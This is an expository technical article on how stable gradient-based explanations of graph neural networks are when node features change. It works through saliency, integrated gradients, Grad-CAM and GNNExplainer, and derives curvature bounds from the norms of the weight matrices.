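# How stable gradient-based explanations of graph neural networks are when node features change

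## Graph networks, gradients and norms

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of nodes connected by edges. The nodes stand for objects such as atoms, documents or loan applicants, and each edge joins a pair of related nodes. Every node has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The network may predict a label for each node, such as whether an applicant will repay, or a property of the whole graph, such as the energy of a molecule. A gradient-based explanation of a prediction ranks the features by how strongly the output responds to a small change in each one.

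Two applicants with nearly the same features and the same prediction can receive very different rankings. The size of the difference depends partly on the network's weights, and describing that dependence requires some matrix notation and a little calculus beyond single-variable derivatives.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph has n nodes, each with d features. The feature matrix X is n × d, and row u is the feature vector x_u of node u. The adjacency matrix A is n × n, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) tested their model on citation graphs including Cora, which has 2,708 documents as nodes, 5,429 citation links as edges and 1,433 word features per document. Cora's X is therefore 2,708 × 1,433. A feature perturbation changes some entries of X slightly and leaves A unchanged.

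Most graph networks work by message passing, a scheme that Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, set out after noticing that at least eight earlier models followed it. Each node collects a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up, and combines the sum with its own current vector to produce a new vector. One round of this is a layer. The simplest version keeps one weight matrix (a table of numbers fitted in training) for the node itself and another for its neighbours:

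h_u = activation( W_self x_u + W_nbr Σ x_v ), with the sum over the neighbours v of u.

The activation is a fixed function that the layer applies to each number separately. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) uses this form in its proofs about explanations, with softplus, a smooth version of the common ReLU, as the activation. An ordinary layer that doesn't use neighbours comes next, followed by softmax, which turns that layer's scores into probabilities.

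Kipf and Welling's graph convolution instead updates all nodes at once with a single weight matrix:

H' = activation( Â H W ).

Here H holds the current vectors of all nodes, one per row, and equals X at the start. Â is built by adding an edge from every node to itself and then scaling each entry by the number of edges at its two ends. If u has d_u neighbours and v has d_v, the entry for a linked pair is 1/√((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)). Kipf and Welling began with separate parameters for a node and its neighbours, and merged them to limit overfitting and save computation. The merged matrix had eigenvalues as large as 2 (an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it preserves), so a deep stack of layers could make the numbers grow very large. Their rescaled Â prevents this. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common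 Layer Equation*, give a range for the eigenvalues of I − Â which implies that those of Â are greater than −1 and at most 1, so multiplying by Â never lengthens a vector.

The plain sum in the other form offers no such protection. If a node has 100 neighbours and a single feature rises by 0.1 at each of them, the sum rises by 10. Any guarantee based on the weights also has to account for this contribution from the graph.

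### How far a feature reaches

Suppose three nodes are connected in a row, 1–2–3, with one feature each. After one layer, node 1 has mixed in the feature of node 2 but nothing from node 3. Node 2 has also mixed in the feature of node 3, so a second layer carries that feature to node 1. With L layers, a node's output depends on features up to L hops (edges) away. *Reachability is not enough* (2026) proves this by induction. A node starts out depending only on itself, and each layer can at most add whatever its neighbours already depended on. Shortcuts that add a node's earlier vector back in do not extend the range. Beyond L hops, the derivative of the output with respect to a feature is exactly zero, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that no choice of weights can change that. L counts only message-passing layers, so the network in Agarwal and colleagues'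 proof, which has one message-passing layer and one ordinary layer, reaches a single hop.

Within range, a node's influence usually weakens with distance. For the three nodes in a row, the entries of Â for nodes 1 and 2 and for nodes 2 and 3 are both 1/√6, and the entry of Â² for nodes 1 and 3 is their product, 1/6. If every weight is 1 and all the features are positive, raising the feature of node 3 by 0.6 raises the two-layer output at node 1 by 0.1. *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature* (Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues, 2021) gives a general bound. For two nodes exactly L hops apart, the derivative of one node's L-layer output with respect to the other's input features is at most (αβ)^L times the matching entry of Â^L, where α bounds the slope of the function that updates vectors and β bounds the slope of the function that forms messages. If the graph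 around a node branches like a tree, that entry shrinks exponentially with distance.

The L-hop rule assumes that each update uses only a node and its neighbours. Graph Transformers violate this assumption by design, since every node can draw on every other. The assumption can also fail unintentionally. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports that, in sequence-labelling models, normalising with statistics pooled over the whole sequence can supply context from outside the architecture's nominal range. Pooling statistics over all the nodes in a graph network would presumably have the same effect.

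### Gradients, norms and Lipschitz constants

The gradient of a function of several numbers is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input. For f(x₁, x₂) = 1.5x₁² + 2x₂², the gradient is (3x₁, 4x₂), which equals (3, 4) at the point (1, 1). From that point, a small step in x₂ changes f about four-thirds as much as an equal step in x₁. Gradient-based explanation methods use such numbers as importance scores. However, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) caution in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that a gradient shows sensitivity, which may not match importance. When the output is a vector, its partial derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian.

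A norm measures size. The norm of a vector is its ordinary length, so (3, 4) has norm 5. Two matrix norms matter here. Let W be the matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which sends (a, b) to (3a, 4b).

- The spectral norm is the most that W can stretch a vector of length 1. The vector (0, 1) becomes (0, 4), and no other vector of length 1 does better, so the spectral norm is 4.
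- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries: √(9 + 16) = 5.

The Frobenius norm is easier to compute than the spectral norm and never smaller, so it can always serve as a conservative substitute. Agarwal and colleagues use the largest Frobenius norm of a Jacobian as an upper bound on how fast a function can change. This bound can be considerably looser than one based on the spectral norm. For example, the 100 × 100 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, has spectral norm 1 but Frobenius norm 10.

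The norm of a layer's weight matrix, or layer weight norm, is easy to confuse with layer normalisation, which many networks also contain. In this subject, "small layer norms" always refers to the weights. The weight norm is a number computed from the trained matrix without running the network. Layer normalisation is an operation the network performs on each input, subtracting the mean of a layer's activations and dividing by their standard deviation. The pair (1, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (−1, 1), and so does (10, 30). Dividing by a small standard deviation can greatly enlarge a change. The pair (1.000, 1.002) becomes (−1, 1) and the pair (1.002, 1.000) becomes (1, −1), so a shift of about 0.003 grows a thousandfold, whatever the weight matrices are. Software usually adds a small constant to the variance, which reduces the effect. Agarwal and colleagues treat the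 two separately in their theorem on GraphMASK, a method that learns which edges a network can do without. The constant in that theorem multiplies the weight norm by separate factors for the normalisation and for softplus.

A Lipschitz constant extends the idea of a largest stretch to nonlinear functions. It is the largest ratio of the change in output to the change in input, over all pairs of inputs. The function f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has a constant of 5, because the step from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and raises the output by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and no step of length 1 raises it by more. If a function with constant 2 feeds into one with constant 3, the combination has a constant of at most 2 × 3 = 6. Applying this rule across a network's layers gives a bound on how fast its output can change, based on the norms of the weight matrices, the slopes of the activations and the stretch due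 to the graph.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, whose entries measure how each partial derivative changes as each input changes. For 1.5x₁² + 2x₂², whose gradient is (3x₁, 4x₂), the Hessian has 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its spectral norm is 4. Moving from (1, 1) to (1, 1.1) changes the gradient from (3, 4) to (3, 4.4), so an input shift of 0.1 moves the gradient by 0.4. The largest spectral norm of the Hessian over all inputs is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, or curvature bound.

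### An output that changes slowly and a gradient that changes slowly

A function can have a small Lipschitz constant and a large curvature bound, or the reverse, because the first limits how fast the output changes and the second limits how fast the gradient changes. The linear function 1000x has a Lipschitz constant of 1000, but its slope is the same everywhere, so its curvature bound is zero and an explanation built from the slope would never change.

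ReLU, the activation used in many networks, returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output never changes by more than its input does, so it is 1-Lipschitz. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. From −0.001 to 0.001, the output rises by only 0.001, but the slope rises by 1, which is 500 times the step of 0.002. This ratio grows without limit as the two points approach zero from opposite sides, so ReLU has no finite curvature bound.

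A gradient can change quickly even when the function has no sharp corners. The function sin(100x)/100 is smooth and 1-Lipschitz, with values between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope swings between 1 and −1 each time x advances by about 0.03. Softplus rounds off the corner of ReLU, and how much that helps depends on beta, the parameter that sets how sharply it bends. Between x = −0.001 and x = 0.001, the slope of softplus rises by 0.0005 when beta is 1 and by about 0.46 when beta is 1,000.

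A bound on how fast a function's output changes only weakly limits how much its gradient can change. If the function has Lipschitz constant K, its gradient has norm at most K, so its gradients at any two inputs differ by at most 2K. This 2K bound is the same for small and large perturbations, and it allows any change in the ranking of the features.

### Stability, and why a refused applicant might care

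Suppose a lender's network scores each applicant's risk, and the features of neighbouring applicants stay fixed. Let x₁ be the share of income spent on existing debts and x₂ the share of available credit in use. The score is the larger of the two, which a network can compute with ReLU as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.8. An applicant with features (0.901, 0.900) scores 0.901. The gradient is (1, 0), so the explanation attributes the refusal to existing debt alone. A month later, the applicant's features are (0.900, 0.901). The score and decision are unchanged, but the gradient is now (0, 1), so the explanation attributes the refusal to credit use alone.

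This network's output is 1-Lipschitz, and when the network is written as two layers, its weight matrices have modest spectral norms of about 1.6 and 1.4. Even so, the gradient changed a thousand times as much as the features.

An explanation is stable if it barely changes when the node features change slightly and the prediction stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a requirement for a reliable explanation, and their definition also allows small changes to the edges. Instability is the distance between the explanations before and after the change, which researchers measure in several ways. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro, 2019) uses "stability" in another common sense, to mean that the network's output changes little when the edges do. A network could be stable in that sense and still have unstable explanations.

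The question is how far the explanation can move when the features change slightly and the prediction does not, and whether the norms of the weight matrices can limit that movement. This matters to the applicant because the explanation suggests what to do next. Someone who spent the month paying down debt would now learn that debt no longer counts. It also matters to a reviewer at the lender who checks explanations for signs of bias, since a suspicious reason may disappear when someone rounds a figure differently.

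Both gradients in the example are correct at their own points, so the flip does not show that the explanation was wrong. The flip reflects a real corner in the lender's formula, and an explanation that hid the corner would be more stable but less faithful to the model. An explanation that named the same feature for every applicant would be perfectly stable but uninformative. Stability is therefore useful only with some assurance that the explanation still describes the network.

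## How gradient explanations of a graph network are computed

The gradient of the lender's formula had two entries, one for each input. A graph network's gradient has one entry for every feature of every node, or about 3.9 million on Cora. To produce an explanation, someone has to choose which output to differentiate and how to condense the entries into a ranking. These choices can change which feature ranks first, even when the network and the input stay the same.

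### The backward pass

The computation starts from a single number that the network produces. For node classification, this is usually the logit, the score of one class at one target node before softmax. It can also be the probability after softmax, or the loss that training minimises (usually minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class).

The software runs the network forwards and stores the value that enters each activation. It then applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, a procedure known as backpropagation. Training uses the same procedure to find how the loss depends on the weights. For an explanation, the weights stay fixed and the features are the variables. For Kipf and Welling's layer, H' = activation( Â H W ), one backward step is

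G = Â ( G' ∘ S ) Wᵀ.

G' is the gradient with respect to the layer's output H', and G is the gradient with respect to its input H. S holds the slope of the activation at each stored value, ∘ multiplies matching entries, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Repeating this step back to the first layer gives an n × d matrix with one row per node and one column per feature.

The weights and the graph are the same for every input, so if the output is a logit, the features can affect this matrix only through the slopes in S. With ReLU, the matrix stays constant until a unit switches on or off, then jumps. With softplus, it varies smoothly.

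### Three nodes by hand

Take the three nodes in a row again, 1–2–3, now with two features each, measured as deviations from an average so that they can be negative. Node 1 is the target. Its features are (−1, 0.4) and those of node 2 are (1.5, 0.5). The network has one message-passing layer with softplus (beta = 1):

h₁ = softplus( W_self x₁ + W_nbr x₂ ).

W_self has rows (2, 0) and (0, −1), and W_nbr has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). The sum inside the brackets is (−2, −0.4) + (2, 1.5) = (0, 1.1), and softplus maps this to (0.69, 1.39). A final layer uses these hidden values to compute a score of 2 × 0.69 + 4 × 1.39 = 6.94 for class A and 4 × 1.39 = 5.55 for class B. Softmax then gives class A a probability of 0.8.

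To explain the score of class A, start with its weights on the two hidden values, (2, 4). As Agarwal and colleagues derive, the slope of softplus at z is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−z), which is 0.5 at 0 and about 0.75 at 1.1. Multiplying the weights by the slopes gives (1, 3). The last step carries these two numbers back through the columns of the weight matrices:

- Node 1, feature 1: 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2
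- Node 1, feature 2: 0 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −3
- Node 2, feature 1: 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 4
- Node 2, feature 2: 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1

Node 3's row is (0, 0) because the node is two hops from the target and the network has one message-passing layer. The −3 means raising the target's second feature by 0.01 lowers class A's score by about 0.03.

If node 2 were the target, nodes 1 and 3 would receive identical rows of the gradient whatever their features were, because this layer adds the neighbours' vectors before applying any weights. The gradient shows how the score responds to the sum but does not show which neighbour contributed most to it.

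The first hidden value is exactly 0, where ReLU has its corner. If the target's first feature changed from −1.001 to −0.999, using ReLU in place of softplus would make the target's gradient jump from (0, −4) to (4, −4). With softplus, the gradient's first entry changes from 1.998 to 2.002 and its second entry stays the same.

### From the matrix to a ranking

The table shows how the target's explanation depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network.

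| Output | Nodes counted | Treatment of signs | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | Target | Kept | 2 | −3 | Feature 1 |
| Score of A | Target | Absolute values | 2 | 3 | Feature 2 |
| Score of A | Target and neighbour | Absolute values, added | 6 | 4 | Feature 1 |
| Probability of A | Target | Absolute values | 0.32 | 0 | Feature 1 |
| Loss, if A is correct | Target | Kept | −0.4 | 0 | Feature 2 |

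Ranking features by signed gradient puts first the feature that would raise the output most, while ranking by absolute value puts first the one with the largest effect in either direction. Papers call both saliency, and Yuan and colleagues describe a version that squares the gradient. Squaring ranks a single node's features in the same order as absolute values, but it gives large entries more weight in a sum over several nodes.

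The choice of output matters because the probability depends on the difference between the two class scores. The target's second feature has the largest effect on the score of A, but it lowers both scores by the same amount and so has no effect on the probability. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by p(1 − p), and the gradient of the loss is the same gradient multiplied by −(1 − p). Both factors shrink toward zero as p approaches 1. At p = 0.999 they are about 0.001 in size, so two explanations can be very close together just because all their entries are tiny. A distance between gradients is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which output was differentiated.

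Agarwal and colleagues describe the plain gradient as the gradient of the classification score, but their proof differentiates the loss. The proof also has a sign error, because it uses the true label minus the prediction instead of the prediction minus the true label. This error reverses every sign in the explanation but doesn't change the distance between two explanations.

Their definition keeps only the target's own row, which suits an applicant who wants to know what to change about their own finances but leaves out the neighbours, which may matter more. Comparing nodes requires condensing each row to a single number, and the choice of method can change the ranking. In the example, adding absolute values ties nodes 1 and 2 at 5, while taking the norm of each row puts node 2 ahead by 4.1 to 3.6. If the network predicts a property of the whole graph, there is no target row, so every node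 counts.

Many studies then keep only the highest-ranked features or edges. Agarwal and colleagues keep the top 25% in their experiments, or about seven of the 27 features in a credit graph. This produces a mask of ones and zeros that omits the size of the gradients. If a gradient changes from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), it moves by less than 0.03, but the top feature is replaced. Doubling every entry changes the gradient much more without changing the mask. Without further assumptions, a bound on the distance between gradients therefore does not limit how much a top-k list can change.

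A raw gradient also depends on a feature's units. If a lender switches from recording income in euros to thousands of euros, and adjusts the network's weights to match, the gradient for income becomes 1,000 times larger although no prediction changes.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Multiplying each gradient by the value of its feature removes the dependence on units:

score of feature i at node u = x_{u,i} × ∂s/∂x_{u,i},

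where s is the chosen output. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Explanations of Graph Neural Networks for Dynamic Stability Assessment*, trace the idea to linear models, where a coefficient times its feature is that feature's whole contribution to the output. In the three-node example the products are −2 and −1.2 for the target and 6 and 0.5 for node 2. By absolute value, the target's first feature now outranks its second.

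Multiplying the gradient by the input adds a source of instability. The function 1000x has a constant gradient of 1,000, but gradient times input rises from 1,000 at x = 1 to 1,010 at x = 1.01. Guaranteeing that this method is stable therefore requires a bound on how large the gradient is, as well as on how fast it changes.

Integrated gradients deals with a different problem, known as saturation. Consider an output that equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 10 the slope is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input give x no importance, although the output would fall to 0 if x did. The remedy is to average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input X̄ to the actual input X:

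IG_{u,i} = (x_{u,i} − x̄_{u,i}) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂x_{u,i} ( X̄ + α(X − X̄) ) dα.

With a baseline of 0, the average slope between 0 and 10 is 0.1, and the formula returns 10 × 0.1 = 1, the full rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum. Sadric and colleagues use 50 steps, which takes about 50 times as many backward passes as a plain gradient.

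For the three nodes, with a baseline of zero for every feature, integrated gradients assigns −2.00 and −1.01 to the target and 5.29 and 0.50 to node 2. These add up to 2.78, the rise in the score of A from 4.16 at the baseline to 6.94. The gradient-times-input values add up to 3.3 because they are calculated as if the slopes at the actual input stayed the same all the way to zero.

The choice of baseline can also change the explanation. Agarwal and colleagues mention vectors of zeros or ones, and their formula varies only the target's features while keeping its neighbours' features fixed. In the example, keeping the neighbours fixed changes the target's attributions to −2.87 and −1.26. Sadric and colleagues use zeros after standardising every feature, so their baseline is a node with average values. When features record a node's type, that average does not match any real type of node.

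### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

These methods came from work on image classifiers. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) applied squared gradients and guided backpropagation to graphs, and *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope and colleagues, 2019) applied Grad-CAM. In 2020, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues compared gradient-based explainers on graphs, including Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Stability was one of the properties they considered, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

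Guided backpropagation changes the rule for going back through a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient g through a unit if the unit was active, and blocks it otherwise. The guided version also blocks g when it is negative:

passed back = g if the unit was active and g > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Guided backpropagation is meant to keep only evidence in favour of the output, because negative gradients are harder to interpret, as Yuan and colleagues explain. However, the result may no longer be the gradient of the network's output. Suppose the target is class B's score minus class A's in the three-node example. The gradient at the hidden values is (−2, 0). If the softplus layer follows the same rule, guided backpropagation blocks the −2 and returns zero for every feature. The true gradient for the target is (−2, 0), so the explanation is blank even though the first feature matters. A bound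 on the network's gradient does not automatically apply to the result of guided backpropagation.

Grad-CAM scores nodes instead of features. It takes the vectors h_u that the last message-passing layer computes for each node, and averages the gradient of the output with respect to each component k over all n nodes:

a_k = (1/n) Σ_u ∂s/∂h_{u,k}, and score of node u = Σ_k a_k h_{u,k}.

Implementations commonly set negative scores to zero. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), works only on networks that average the node vectors and feed the average to one linear layer. It uses that layer's weights w_k in place of a_k. For such a network, the derivative in Grad-CAM is w_k/n at every node, so the two methods rank nodes identically. The a_k are then constants, and a node's score changes only as fast as its vector h_u does. An ordinary Lipschitz bound on the network's layers therefore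 limits the instability of the explanation, without a curvature bound.

Yuan and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM applies to graph classification but not node classification, and that it assumes a node's final vector reflects the importance of that node's input. This is a strong assumption after several rounds of message passing, because the vector also contains information from the node's neighbours.

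### Edge gradients and other explainers

An explanation can also score edges. If each edge has a weight ω, equal to 1 in the original graph, the derivative of the output with respect to ω measures how the output responds when that edge is slightly weakened. In the three-node example, weakening the message from node 2 scales both of its features at once, so the derivative is the sum of node 2's gradient-times-input values, 6 + 0.5 = 6.5. Because an edge's score depends on node features, a feature perturbation can change the ranking of edges even if the edges stay the same.

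Stability experiments also include explainers that do not rank features by a gradient, for comparison. GNNExplainer and GraphMASK are perturbation-based. For each prediction, GNNExplainer searches for a mask over edges and features that removes as much as possible while keeping the prediction intact. GraphMASK trains a function in advance that predicts, for each edge in each layer, whether a learned constant can replace the message. GraphLIME is a surrogate method that fits a simpler model to the network's predictions for the nodes around the target and takes each feature's importance from that model's coefficients.

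He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) found in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that some of these methods are closer to gradients than their descriptions suggest. GNNExplainer adjusts its edge mask by gradient descent, so the edge gradients determine which way each mask value moves. Keeping an edge maximizes GNNExplainer's main objective if the edge's gradient is positive at every weight between 0 and 1, and removing the edge does so if the gradient is negative at every weight. They prove that for a network with one linear layer and two classes, the best mask keeps exactly the edges that contribute positively, so GNNExplainer in this case amounts to taking the sign of each edge gradient and ignoring its size.

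They tested this by comparing GNNExplainer's mask with one that keeps every edge with a positive gradient. For a one-layer linear network that predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours, the two masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means the same direction). For a four-layer network that predicted the distance to the nearest infected node, the similarity was 0.85. On real data, few edge gradients changed sign between edge weights of 1 and 0 when the network classified nodes, but almost all of them did when it classified whole graphs. The condition behind the result therefore fails for most edges in graph classification. He and colleagues acknowledge that their theory mostly covers linear networks with two classes and treats each edge separately.

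He and colleagues did not perturb node features, but their result suggests that GNNExplainer would be fragile for edges with gradients near zero. A small change in features could switch such an edge from kept to removed, while an edge with a large gradient should not switch.

The study also compares edge gradients with occlusion, which removes an edge and measures how much the output falls. The two agree exactly in a linear network if one treats each layer's copy of an edge separately, but they differ in the three-node example because of the softplus. Removing the edge from node 2 lowers the score of A from 6.94 to 2.31, a fall of 4.63, whereas the gradient gave 6.5.

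### Gradient explanations of a power-grid model

Sadric and colleagues recently compared the gradient methods on a single trained network. For each node of an electricity grid, the network predicts the probability that the grid stays within its operating limits after a fault. The data consist of 1,000 synthetic grids with 70 to 80 nodes each and nine features per node. "Stability" in the study's title refers to the grid, and the experiments do not measure whether explanations remain stable when node features are perturbed.

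Five gradient methods (saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and the related method deconvolution) ranked the same three features highest: whether the node is a load, whether it is an inverter, and a time constant of the inverter. Shapley value sampling, which estimates each feature's average effect when added to different combinations of other features, gave the same top three. The signs of the scores were less consistent. Guided backpropagation reversed the signs for the load and inverter features, which Sadric and colleagues attribute to its altered backward rule, and deconvolution gave the time constant a positive score where other methods gave a negative one.

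The agreement on the top three features is weaker evidence than it may seem, because these features dominate the data. When the researchers trained the network on only the node types and the properties of the power lines, leaving out the continuous measurements at the nodes, it explained 90% of the variance in the target. With only the continuous features, it explained about 2%. Methods that agree when features differ this much in importance could easily disagree about features of similar importance.

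The rankings are also totals over many nodes, which can differ from the ranking at a single node. In a second dataset with known physics, the network predicted the active power at each node, which depends on the voltages at the node and its direct neighbours. For one node that the researchers examined, integrated gradients correctly ranked the voltage angle first. Over all nodes together, reactive power came first, although it does not appear in the equation and is only correlated with active power. An overall ranking could likewise stay constant while the explanations of individual nodes change, so it cannot replace a node-by-node comparison.

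In the fault-prediction task, integrated gradients assigned about 45% of the attribution to a typical node's own features and the rest to its neighbourhood. For the most stable inverters and the least stable loads, the direct neighbours received more attribution than the node itself. An explanation that keeps only the target's row would omit more than half of the attribution in both cases, and any instability in that part.

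Sadric and colleagues also tried GNNExplainer but left it out of their main analysis. Its results matched the gradient methods' results only with a learning rate of 0.01 and 200 training steps, and other settings gave unstable attributions. A plain gradient has no such settings, so with the output and the reduction fixed, any difference between two gradient explanations comes from the inputs.

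## What layer norms prove about changes in a gradient

The gradient of a score differs between two inputs only because the score is nonlinear between them. If the activations are smooth, the weight norms limit how fast the gradient can change. Anyone with the trained weights and the graph can compute that limit without running the network.

### From curvature to a change in the gradient

Write all the node features as one long vector x, let s be the chosen score, and let δ be a perturbation. On the straight line from x to x + δ, each small step changes the gradient by the Hessian times that step. Adding up the changes gives

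∇s(x + δ) − ∇s(x) = ∫₀¹ Hess s(x + tδ) δ dt.

The curvature bound C is the largest spectral norm the Hessian can have, so

‖∇s(x + δ) − ∇s(x)‖ ≤ C ‖δ‖.

For 1.5x₁² + 2x₂², the earlier shift in x₂ reached this limit exactly. Unlike the 2K bound, this one shrinks with the perturbation.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the same integral. They allow any curve between the two inputs and multiply the largest Hessian norm by the curve's length, so the straight line gives the tightest bound. They study perturbations that leave the output nearly unchanged, but the inequality holds without that condition. It also covers explanations that keep only the target's row, because part of a vector is never longer than the whole.

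### Why some weight norms appear squared

It remains to find C. For a fully connected network with L layers, Theorem 1 of Dombrowski and colleagues bounds the Hessian by a sum with one term per layer:

‖Hess s‖ ≤ Σ_{m=1}^{L} ( ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖W_m‖² · ‖W_{m+1}‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ ) · a^{L+m−2} · b.

The constant a is the activation's steepest slope, and b is the largest absolute value of its second derivative. For softplus, a = 1 and b = β/4. The weight norms are squared up to layer m and appear to the first power in later layers.

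Two layers with one number each are enough to show why. Write σ for softplus and take s(x) = σ(w₂ σ(w₁x)), with z₁ = w₁x and z₂ = w₂ σ(z₁). The slope is

s′ = σ′(z₂) w₂ σ′(z₁) w₁.

Both σ′(z₂) and σ′(z₁) depend on x, so the product rule gives one term for each:

s″ = σ″(z₂) [w₂ σ′(z₁) w₁]² + σ′(z₂) w₂ σ″(z₁) w₁².

The first term contains the curvature of the second activation, and both weights are squared. The second term contains the curvature of the first activation, and only w₁ is squared. Weights in the layers before a curved activation appear squared because they scale the perturbation before it reaches the activation, and the backward pass then scales the resulting change in slope by the same weights. The layers after the activation act only on the backward pass, so their weights appear only once.

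The same pattern holds for any function f applied to the output of another function g. The curvature of the composition is at most C_f K_g² + K_f C_g, where K is a Lipschitz constant and C is a curvature bound. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses a theorem of this kind to derive its estimates without writing out the Hessian.

Theorem 1 uses Frobenius norms, but spectral norms also work and are never larger. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived an exact formula that makes this easy to check:

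Hess s = Σ_m B_mᵀ diag( f_m ∘ σ″(z_m) ) B_m.

B_m is the Jacobian of the values entering activation m with respect to the input, and f_m is the gradient of the score with respect to that activation's outputs. The squares arise because B_m appears on both sides. The spectral norm of B_m is at most the product of the first m weight norms and the slopes between them. Each entry of f_m is at most the corresponding product for the later layers.

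### The bound for graph convolutions

The extension to graphs below is an original derivation, not a published theorem, and the same goes for the numbers calculated from it.

In a layer σ( Â H W ), changing H by Δ changes the value inside the brackets by Â Δ W. Measured as the root of the sum of squared entries, this change is at most ‖Â‖ ‖W‖ times the size of Δ. Each weight norm in the bound therefore picks up a factor of ‖Â‖. If L convolutions are followed by a readout vector r, which turns the target's final vector into a score, then

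C ≤ ‖r‖ b Σ_{m=1}^{L} ‖Â‖^{L+m} ( ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖W_m‖² · ‖W_{m+1}‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ ) a^{L+m−2}.

‖Â‖ has to be a spectral norm here, because the Frobenius norm of Â can grow with the number of nodes even when the graph has no edges.

With Kipf and Welling's scaling, multiplying a vector by Â never lengthens it. The vector whose entry at each node is the square root of that node's number of edges, counting the self-loop, keeps its length. Therefore ‖Â‖ = 1, and the graph does not increase the bound.

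For a network with three layers, softplus activations with β = 1, a readout of norm 1 and weight matrices that each have spectral norm w, the bound is (w⁴ + w⁵ + w⁶)/4.

| Spectral norm of each W | Lipschitz bound on the score | Curvature bound | Largest gradient change for ‖δ‖ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 8 | 28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 27 | 263.25 | 2.63 |

Tripling the weight norms multiplies the Lipschitz bound by 27 and the curvature bound by 351. At a norm of 3, the curvature bound is weaker than the 2K bound of 54 for perturbations larger than about 0.21.

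A plain sum over neighbours uses the adjacency matrix A instead. If a graph consists of one node linked to 100 neighbours that have no other links, A has spectral norm 10. If every node has 100 neighbours, the norm is 100. Replacing Â with a matrix of norm 10 raises the first curvature bound in the table from 0.75 to 277,500. When layers use separate weight matrices for a node and its neighbours, each layer's factor is ‖W_self‖ + ‖A‖ ‖W_nbr‖.

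When only the target's features change, normalisation can help more than the table suggests. Suppose every node has 99 neighbours, so each nonzero entry of Â is 1/100. A change at one node then reaches 100 nodes, including itself, at a hundredth of its original size, so the overall change is a tenth as large. For the target's own row of the gradient, this tenfold reduction applies in both copies of the first layer, so the curvature bound falls by a factor of 100. The limit on the size of that row falls by a factor of 10, so the gain relative to the gradient is tenfold.

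Published bounds for graph networks under feature perturbations mostly concern the output. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir et al., 2024) bounds the probability that such a perturbation moves the output by more than a threshold. Its bound for graph convolutions multiplies the weight norms, each appearing once, by a sum over normalised walks through the graph. This sum tends to be larger in dense graphs. For graph isomorphism networks, which add up neighbours' vectors, the bound includes the maximum number of neighbours. This bound stays above zero even when the perturbation is zero, so it is of little use for small changes. Neither bound limits the change in the gradient.

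The results above apply to the gradient of a score. With two classes, let s be the difference between their scores, with Lipschitz constant K. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p)∇s, and p(1 − p) also changes with the input, so the curvature bound becomes C/4 + 0.096K². For the loss, the bound is C + K²/4. In the middle row of the table, the bound is about 13 for the probability and 44 for the loss, compared with 28 for the score.

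### How loose the bound is

A graph with one node and one feature allows an exact comparison between the bound and the maximum second derivative, because Â is 1 and each weight matrix is a single number. With three weights of 1 and no biases, the network simplifies to ln(3 + eˣ), whose second derivative is at most 0.25, while the bound is 0.75. The maximum is about 4.9 and the bound 28 when the weights are 2, and about 24 and 263 when they are 3.

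This case is favourable because a chain of single numbers has only one direction. The remaining gap arises because the terms of the sum cannot all reach their maximum together. Softplus's second derivative is largest where its slope is 0.5, but the other terms use a slope of 1 at the same point.

With several features, the spectral norms also don't show which directions each layer stretches. If one layer multiplies two features by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2, the two matrices together leave every vector unchanged. But each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product of the norms allows a stretch of 4. Frobenius norms can make the bound much looser. If all three weight matrices are 64 × 64 identities, their spectral norms are 1 and their Frobenius norms are 8, so using Frobenius norms raises the bound from 0.75 to 74,752.

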